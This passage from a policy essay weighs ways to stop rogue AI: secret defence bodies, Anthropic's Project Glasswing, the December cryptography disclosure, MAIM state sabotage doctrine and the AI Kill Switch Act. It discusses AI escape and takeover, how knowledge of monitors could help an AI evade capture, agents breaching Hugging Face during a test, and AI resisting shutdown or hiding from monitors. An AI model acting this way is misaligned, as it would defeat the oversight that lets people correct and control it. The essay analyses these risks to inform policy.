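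An AI with internet access could look up the plan and design its attack around it, even if the plan had been kept out of its training data. Bengio gave this as a reason for not publishing the work in the usual academic way. He also argued that whoever builds a rogue AI will probably rely on the latest published research, so defenders who keep their own advances secret have a better chance of staying ahead.

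The usual case for openness about weapons is also weaker here. States reveal at least roughly what weapons they have because a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful rogue AI, which might not weigh potential losses as a government does and might have nothing that sanctions or lawsuits could threaten. If they are right, defenders would lose little by concealing what they can do.

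Their paper is mostly about American defence planning in general, and only a small part covers rogue AI. To deal with rogue AI, they recommend disciplined monitoring to complement what the companies do, including a machine, cut off from all networks, that researchers could use to study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They want tighter secrecy about operations. They also want the government to start preparing dedicated teams now, with resources already in place, in case a malicious AI escapes human control. They add that all of this would need legislation, but they don't say what equipment the teams would have or who would command them. They have some stake in the matter, since they also recommend a large new computing facility and a new organisation for the national laboratories, but their point about training data doesn't depend on that.

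The argument justifies secrecy only for details that an AI could use to avoid capture, such as the signs that monitors look for or the software flaws that a response team would use to get into a machine. It gives no reason to hide the team's existence, its budget, the law it works under or the official who gives the order. An AI able to plan an escape would already expect someone to try to stop it, and would gain little from learning the agency's name.

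Secrecy would also make the organisation's work harder. A hosting company that found strangers in its machines would remove them, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, and would have no one to call to check whether they were defenders. Parliaments can't easily pass a law for a body they don't know about. So although the case for secret methods is fairly strong, it gives almost no support for keeping the organisation itself secret.

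Secret methods are only as safe as the computers that store them, and OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. Secrecy would at least mean that a rogue AI had to break into a defence body's files before it could read the whole plan.

### Project Glasswing

In 2026 AI companies twice shared dangerous knowledge with only a chosen group. The secrets were weaknesses in software and in cryptography, most of which AI had helped to find. Neither case involved an attempt to disable an AI system, but the companies had to decide whom to include and what to let everyone else check, as a secret defence body would.

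On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave access to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. More than forty other organisations also got access, but the announcement did not name them.

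Anthropic decided which organisations could join Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after working with existing partners, the security industry and the American government. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and each also had to meet its security requirements. In October Anthropic moved the members into a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. Anthropic still runs the programme, but the government can overrule it; Anthropic reported that an American export control directive had suspended all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

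Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the changing institutional economics of bugs* (2026) pointed out that they had a 244-page report on a model they could not use. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the details have not changed since April. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days, and by early June it had announced that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

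This is a useful model for a defence body because it lets people check a secret later without weakening the secrecy now. It does not show whether Anthropic chose the right insiders. OpenAI announced a rival security programme and said it wanted to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access". The newsletter article *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* described this as a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list. It argued that the project looked like an Anthropic-led club and would be more acceptable with an independent board and its own funding. Anthropic had itself suggested that an independent body might be best placed to do such work in the medium term.

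Anthropic never expected the restriction to last. In June it estimated that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It meant the secrecy to give defenders a head start, and each repaired flaw reduced the need for it.

### The December cryptography statement

In the other case, outsiders could check far less. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

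The companies told the government first, and the two then decided together what to tell everyone else. Their public messages were confused at first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, called for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to withstand future quantum computers). The same day, it joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The price of Bitcoin plunged, and an American official ended up assuring reporters that people "don't need to hoard food", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

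The public could check almost nothing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards, or explained whether the findings broke them completely or only weakened the mathematics behind them. Without these details, rumours spread. The joint statement did not include hashes like those in Glasswing. The best public evidence that the findings were real was that two competitors reported them and the NSA acted on them, but all three were insiders.

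Outsiders had no code or proof to examine for the December findings, but Anthropic had been more open about an earlier set of results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explained how others could verify such claims. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can test it. The AES result is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

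The companies still had good reasons to withhold the details. People could act on the warning without knowing the flaw, because the newer standards use different mathematics and do not share it. Publishing the details would have helped attackers long before most organisations had switched. A defence body could issue the same kind of warning about a rogue AI, telling network operators what to change without saying why.

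Christopher Soghoian, who writes on privacy and security, accepts less secrecy. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the experts who could have explained the danger were staying quiet. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers, leave them free to talk, and speak to the public through NIST, the civilian standards agency, instead of the NSA. He also cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already made the companies shut down AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work. If the report is right, an intelligence agency restricted research for reasons the public could not examine. The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

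### Whether the defenders would build what they fear

An AI strong enough to defeat a rogue AI could itself do great harm if it went wrong. Bengio admits this, writing that nobody knows how to build an AI guaranteed to be safe, and that a defensive AI might go rogue because its operators lost control of it or one of them took it over. Secrecy could make this more likely, since fewer people would be looking for mistakes.

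His main reply is that the other laboratories' systems could contain the failure. This depends on the systems failing independently. Laboratories that share all their progress will also share some of their errors, and if a common training method produced a hidden fault, it might appear in every member's AI. Bengio hoped the laboratories would pursue different approaches while exchanging what they learned, but the more they copied each other's best methods, the less protection there would be in having several laboratories.

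Cost is another difficulty. Bengio wanted the defensive AIs to surpass the rogue ones, which means staying ahead of the best published work in the field. Generous and colleagues mention that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a single computer worth $100 billion. LawZero's C$300 million is large for a non-profit laboratory but tiny by comparison. A network with enough money to lead the field would be one of the largest AI projects in the world, and other countries would have reason to fear it.

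A better reply is LawZero's approach of building defences that do not need a powerful agent. A system that only judges whether another model's action is dangerous has fewer ways to cause harm than one that hunts through networks. Glasswing's partners used a strong AI, but mainly to find and repair flaws in their own software, and those repairs keep out both human attackers and rogue AIs. These approaches greatly weaken the objection for defences that owners install on their own machines. They help much less against a rogue AI that has already spread across other people's computers, where AI built to hunt AI looks most tempting.

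### Auditing secret work

Bengio expected the umbrella organisation to provide checks and balances between countries. Its inspectors could see classified work, and laboratories in different countries could test one another's tools. That would be better than a single agency inspecting itself. But everyone who could see the evidence would belong to the network or depend on it, and they might all come to share a view of the danger. The public would have to trust them without seeing the evidence, as it did in December.

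Secrecy also removes a way of finding errors. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Countermeasures against AI would normally earn trust in the same way. If only a few hundred cleared people are allowed to test a tool by attacking it, it will probably have faults that a larger group would have found, and its users may discover them during an emergency.

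Some remedies have few drawbacks. A defence body could publish hashes of its plans and test results, then release the documents once they were out of date. It could also let outside specialists examine its tools and say publicly whether they worked, without describing them, much as Soghoian wanted for cryptographers. These measures would expose false claims and poor tools but would not give anyone the power to stop a bad operation.

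Delayed publication suits Glasswing better than it would suit a response team. Once a developer repairs a flaw, there is no more reason for secrecy, and everyone can see what the insiders knew. A team that planned to enter machines hosting a rogue AI would want some flaws to stay unrepaired, and criminals could use those flaws against everyone else for as long as the team kept them secret. The American government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to keep such flaws secret or report them, but Soghoian thinks it is biased.

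## The argument for sabotage by rival states

Spy agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them against other governments. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would use the same methods against a rival country's AI projects before those projects produced anything dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that no major power would stand by while another tried to gain sole dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

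The argument is that a state building a superintelligence threatens the survival of other states whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps even a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. If it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Other states will therefore try to disable the project while they still can.

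Hendrycks and his co-authors say these incentives already exist, so MAIM is the default. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that states also have the means. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most AI laboratories is lax.

The paper also recommends this strategy. It argues that states will threaten each other's projects whatever anyone advises, and that agreed rules would make the threats less likely to end in war. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has published a statement urging policymakers to put the strategy into action. The forecast and the advice need to be judged separately, because states might well sabotage each other even if it were a bad idea.

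### From spying to missile strikes

The proposed responses escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival, because it has to know what the rival is building. It would then try covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model). The next steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives two reasons for escalating slowly. The rival gets a chance to back down, and an attacker who doubts that the milder methods will work can find out by trying them.

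In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney was more explicit about what China might do to an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). He lists cyberattacks, hired criminals who cut cables or blow up data centres, the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missiles, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before.

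*Superintelligence Strategy* names several conditions that would keep MAIM stable. States should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They need ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots for the public. They should prepare methods of sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also avoid protecting their AI so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Over time, inspections and other forms of verification would supplement spying.

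Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a first strike, so neither dares to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, listed what made MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own weapons would very likely survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney found each of these features missing or doubtful for AI.

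Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate, while under MAIM they threaten to act first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive an attack, and the victim doesn't need to know who the saboteur was. This answers much of the list, but MAIM also lacks what made MAD fairly calm. A government that can always retaliate can wait when a warning is unclear. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous because the government has to act before its rival finishes.

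### The choice as a game between two states

Without sabotage, the AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma, as RAND explained in a newsletter. The United States and China might both prefer a slower pace, but each fears that slowing down would hand the other a decisive lead. MAIM adds another move. Suppose that one state leads and the other must decide whether to sabotage its project:

| | The other state does nothing | The other state sabotages |
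|---|---|---|
| The leader races | The leader wins dominance or loses control of its AI, and the other state is in danger either way | The bid fails or slows down, and both risk war |
| The leader holds back | The rough balance between them continues | The leader loses a harmless project, and both risk war for nothing |

The other state has to choose without knowing which row it is in. Let *p* be the probability it gives to a real bid for dominance, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop the bid, *D* the damage it expects if the bid goes ahead, and *C* the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. Sabotage is worthwhile when

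*p* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

If *D* is ten times *C* and sabotage works half the time, the state should attack once it thinks a real bid is more than 20% likely. For a government that expects to lose its independence, *D* might be a hundred times *C*. The threshold then falls to 2%, and one alarming intelligence report could be enough. But if *D* is ten times *C* and sabotage works less than one time in ten, an attack isn't worthwhile even if the state is certain the bid is real.

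The leader has a similar calculation to make. Let *q* be the chance that the other state detects the bid and stops it, *W* the value of winning, and *L* the cost of a failed bid compared with never having tried. The threat deters the leader when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *W*.

If the leader would gain twice as much by winning as it would lose by failing, *q* has to be above two thirds. The other state must therefore be good at noticing a bid and at reaching the machines, and the leader must know that it is. The leader must also trust the other state to leave it alone if it holds back, and be able to see that the other state isn't racing in secret. Otherwise it gains nothing by restraint. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage, and suggests that states could increase both.

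Delaney roughly estimated how likely the two governments were to behave this way. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought it 60% likely that it would delay the American project by at least six months, and if that happened, 60% likely that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plausible argument with three uncertain steps can still describe an unlikely outcome.

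Neither government seemed to be thinking along these lines when Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. By his account, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden moment of danger. A few people in Washington have started to consider sabotage. *A former Obama official is now talking about bombing Chinese data centers* (Mark, 2026) describes a report in which Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security discussed how a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes also urged the United States to prepare for responses up to military strikes.

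### Seeing a bid in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a state cannot threaten AI projects it cannot see. Foreign observers can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are hard to detect by satellite. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and hardware than its American equivalents, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report it, and rival states would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories.

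Misjudging a rival's AI program is dangerous in either direction. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a real bid. If each side expects the other to mistake a harmless project for such a bid, each has a reason to strike first. Spying can make things worse, because an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

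In the spring of 2026, American forces came close to acting on a false intelligence report that an analyst at the Special Operations Command had written with a language model. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026). Checking a ship's cargo is much easier than checking how far a laboratory has automated its research.

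Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself. They argue that states would be afraid and badly informed even without MAIM, which at least gives them a reason to accept inspections. MIRI found this circular, because a state needs transparency to know when to carry out its threat, and it needs the threat to get the transparency. Spying could provide that transparency for now, since the laboratories are easy to penetrate, but MAIM would then work best while they stay that way. Delaney points out that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want American developers to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. That is a serious drawback, because criminals and escaped AI agents could use the same weaknesses.

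Even a state with good information would have to decide what counts as a bid for AI dominance. The clearest red line proposed is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human help and designs its own successors. Critics reply that developers will reach this point gradually, with each new model speeding up research a little more, so a government could always decide that the latest step wasn't worth a war. MIRI also thinks that a recursion might happen too quickly for anyone to respond, and that a line drawn so late leaves almost no room for error. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years.

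They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the country's power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened in automated research. A failed power grid is obvious to everyone, even if nobody knows in advance what the response will be.

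### Whether sabotage would stop anything

MIRI expects most attacks to cause delay. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from a saved copy. The essay cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges (machines for enriching uranium) in Iran's nuclear programme. The worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are more varied than those centrifuges and belong to many organisations. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. The essay reports that even missile strikes had not halted AI development in any game observed so far, though it admits that the sample is small.

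*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, describes a more basic problem. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. This makes *L* close to zero in the leader's calculation, and even a small chance of winning is enough to justify racing. To raise *L*, the other state would have to threaten something besides the project, which means escalating towards war.

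Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its machines, which leaves less for research. It might also choose less risky methods if sabotage fell mainly on intelligence recursions. And if it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than the original promise that no power would dare to try. Delay helps most if governments use the time to negotiate.

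The number of targets is another obstacle. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could split training between many places, move it underground or rebuild what they lost. The computing is still fairly concentrated, though. Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block the supply chain for advanced chips for months or years. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states might agree to keep their computing in a few places so that it stays vulnerable.

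The same commenter counted stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the leader's advantage. The theft would also leave two governments with a system that perhaps neither could control.

MAIM could become more dangerous if defences improved unevenly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missiles, without the milder steps that were supposed to give both sides time to stop.

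### Escalation

The victim of an attack decides how to treat it, even if the saboteurs call it limited. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore think that even the middle steps of the escalation ladder risk nuclear war, and prefer to accept the risk of American superintelligence. If the Americans guessed this, they wouldn't believe China's threat of sabotage.

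Rehman and colleagues worried more about what would happen if both sides did believe it. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity for a moment that neither could define. This could happen because, as the 2% threshold in the example above shows, a government will act on weaker evidence the worse it thinks defeat would be.

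RAND saw some signs of this in its own exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants who thought that AGI gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises are weak evidence about real leaders, but they suggest that belief in MAIM's first premise also weakens the checks on acting too soon.

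Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that the danger exists anyway. They say a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They call sabotage self-defence against a bid for total power, and they expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes. They may be right about the incentives, but that doesn't show that a public doctrine of sabotage makes those incentives less dangerous. Rivals might be calmer if they knew where the limits were, or generals who hadn't considered attacking data centres might decide they should be ready to.

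### AGI Rideout

RAND researchers have since proposed making an attack less worthwhile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it and however fast. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than as a way to win or slow the race.

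Under Mazarr's more detailed version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and strengthen infrastructure and disaster recovery. It would disperse, hide and harden its AI facilities, the reverse of what MAIM requires. Mazarr argues that this is closer to MAD, which in his view kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first.

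In the game, resilience makes an attack less attractive by lowering both *s*, because sabotage is less likely to work, and *D*, because falling behind is less of a catastrophe. There is also an economic case for resilience. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries gain from AI only what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so the best-prepared country may come out ahead in the long run.

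A lower *s* also protects a reckless project, which is the weakness of the approach. Rideout leaves a rival free to build a superintelligence it can't control, and resilience might not protect anyone from it. Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would give societies time to adapt. If he is right, resilience is the better policy. The case for sabotage is much stronger if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

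### States compared with a secret society

MAIM is the most developed proposal for disabling other people's AI, and it gives private groups no role. It relies on intelligence agencies and armed forces, which have budgets, chains of command and, in some countries, oversight from legislators and courts. States would also have to make the general threat of sabotage public.

The sabotage itself would often be as secret as anything a private group might do. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. It may still deter rivals, but a victim who can't identify the attacker can't demand an explanation or compensation. Many of the victims would be private companies and their staff. The saboteur's own government might be able to overrule an operation, but no authority above the two states would judge whether the target had been dangerous. MAIM also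 differs in this respect from using force to uphold a treaty that both sides have signed.

### Why the threat may not work on a rogue AI

Generous and colleagues doubt that threats would deter a rogue AI, and add that even physical force may lose its effect once such a system can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. A government may give up a project to save its data centres, but an AI with copies elsewhere might lose little if a data centre were destroyed.

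MAIM therefore has to work earlier, on the people who decide whether to build the system. Its main value against rogue AI is that a government that expects sabotage may forbid an intelligence recursion, one of the more likely routes to a loss of control. The threat of sabotage does less to prevent accidents, because a state can be deterred only from risks it knows it is taking. OpenAI, for instance, never decided to let its agents attack Hugging Face. Private companies also make most American decisions about AI, so a warning from Beijing to Washington might not reach the staff running a test.

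Climbing the ladder step by step is of little use once an AI has escaped. The lower steps are meant to give a government time to reconsider, but a government that has lost control of its AI may be unable to comply even if it wants to. Rivals could still attack the data centre where the system began, which would help if the system had not yet spread. If it had, the attack would start a conflict with the state whose cooperation they needed to find the other copies.

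## The argument for public law and no other force

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) argues against the use of force by anyone except governments. Four years earlier, he had argued that survival might require a pivotal act by one group. The essay appeared after attacks at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, including one in which someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house.

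Yudkowsky condemned the violence and wrote that all the leaders of the campaign to prevent human extinction by AI were begging their supporters to stay peaceful. One commenter had heard that at least two activist groups, Stop AI and Pause AI, had already rejected the suspect's open interest in violence. Some people who want faster AI development had taunted the campaigners for not being violent, implying that anyone who truly feared extinction would be. Yudkowsky asked young readers to consider why their opponents would do this. He thought the taunters expected violence to hurt the campaign more than the companies, and he agreed with them.

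### Why force should be lawful

Yudkowsky acknowledges that law is backed by force. If someone refuses to pay taxes, refuses to pay the fine and then tries to escape from jail, a guard may shoot them. But in a well-run country people can learn the rules and keep out of trouble, because the violence comes from a few known sources, such as the national, state and city governments. Nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might decide to attack them. He accepts that laws can be unjust, but thinks being able to stay safe by obeying them still matters a great deal to people.

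Yudkowsky also argues that unlawful violence would not work. A ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people in every other country. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close the company down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips, and if a researcher died, somebody else would make their discoveries a few months later. Preventing one coal-fired power station reduces global warming a little, but shutting down 5% of AI research would, in his view, save nobody, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

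Yudkowsky adds that non-violent movements reach their goals more often than violent ones, especially in states with working police. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests broadly agreed, with 80% confidence that violent protests don't work and 90% that peaceful ones do. Another commenter distrusted this record, arguing that violent groups that win tend to hide or excuse what they did, and that few scholars want to publish a paper showing that violence works. These doubts are reasonable, but the argument that AI companies and researchers are replaceable does not depend on the historical record.

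### Whether the argument covers a secret group

Most of the essay is about why violence would be ineffective. Yudkowsky writes that even people who threw away all their morals would gain nothing by it. This is a good reason not to attack an AI company with a petrol bomb, but it depends on the attacker being weak. A pivotal act, if anyone could carry one out, would stop every project at once, so the point about Iceland would no longer apply.

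Yudkowsky's claim that AI companies are replaceable applies even less to a counter-AI group that only wants to disable an AI after it has escaped. He is writing about the development of superintelligence, where stopping one project achieves little because the others carry on. But volunteers who shut down an escaped system that was disrupting hospitals would prevent real harm even if every AI company stayed open.

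The case against such a group therefore has to rest on his argument about predictability. If the raiders keep their rules and targets secret, people cannot find out what would make them a target, so they cannot avoid a raid on their computers. During a raid, they could not tell it from ordinary crime. This would be true even if the group's tools worked perfectly and its members meant well.

One commenter questioned whether predictable force has to come from a state. In the English Civil War, Parliament justified fighting the king by citing rules he was breaking, and many governments today use violence arbitrarily. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by limiting his claim to well-run states. His principle supports force under known rules, whoever uses it. A private group could in theory publish its rules and follow them, but a secret group could not.

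### A treaty with force behind it

Yudkowsky wants an international law, and he summarises a treaty that MIRI has drafted. It would put the expensive specialised chips used to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision. The aim is to stop AI from becoming more capable well before it reaches superintelligence. He wants a cautious limit because nobody knows how much further development can safely go.

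Gathering the chips together would also make cheating easier to recognise. Inspectors would know where the chips ought to be, and an unmonitored data centre would break the treaty whatever its owner intended, whereas under MAIM a government has to guess whether a rival's data centre is part of a bid for dominance. Counting chips does not reveal better algorithms, though, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly dangerous systems as developers learned to do more with less hardware.

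The states that signed the treaty would enforce it. Yudkowsky imagines North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats explain that the United States and China are terrified and that North Korea must shut it down. If that failed, he would have the treaty states destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even at some risk that North Korea would use one of its roughly 50 nuclear bombs in return. He sees no reason for the treaty states to use nuclear weapons. He spells this out because wars can start when a government misunderstands a threat. On one view of history, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's politely worded warnings as conciliatory.

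Both MAIM and the treaty could end with missiles hitting a data centre. Under the treaty, however, the states that fired them would have accepted the same limit on themselves and announced it in advance. A country that never signed could also predict the strike and avoid it, which satisfies Yudkowsky's test, but treaties normally bind only their members, so that country would see the strike as an attack by foreign powers.

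Some opponents argue that a worldwide ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that people in the 1940s and 1950s feared the same about nuclear weapons, yet governments greatly slowed their spread without giving inspectors power over everyone's daily life. The precedent is encouraging but mixed, since North Korea, which he names as a country that might defy the ban, built nuclear weapons despite the international effort to prevent it.

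### The AI Kill Switch Act

No government has adopted anything like MIRI's treaty. The main American proposal for a public power to stop AI, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), is much more modest. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026), a survey of the law on stopping AI, calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

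The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would cover companies that operate a large AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar route, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, working through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

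Each company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Any of the following would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
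- Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is far broader than the usual meaning of loss of control. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission. The definition would apply even if staff regained control within minutes.

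The secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have a veto. The secretary could then order any proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would check this by audit or inspection, and the secretary would report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

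A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders, but only after a chance for a hearing. The Attorney General could also go to court.

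The bill had twelve cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page on a site that tracks legislation. It was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants to pass it before the current Congress ends. One supporter quoted by Lieu's office argues that the bill would also help business, because developers who can reliably shut down their agents could sell them in markets where mistakes have serious consequences.

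### What the bill would miss

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Lieu has used the breach to argue for it. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before anyone had connected the intruders with OpenAI, so its drafters could not have had OpenAI's role in mind. The bill's definitions also fit the breach badly.

The breach began inside a test, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. Broadband Breakfast noted that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that companies offer to others. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's faults) as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents on the open internet have left it. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could have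 argued that the exemption still applied. The department would have had to settle the question while the agents were running.

The revenue test creates another gap. Read literally, it is based on what a company earned from the particular technology in the previous calendar year, so a model released in July would have no revenue to count, however dangerous it was. The secretary could perhaps close this gap when updating the definitions, or by treating a company's successive models as one technology, but the bill does not require either.

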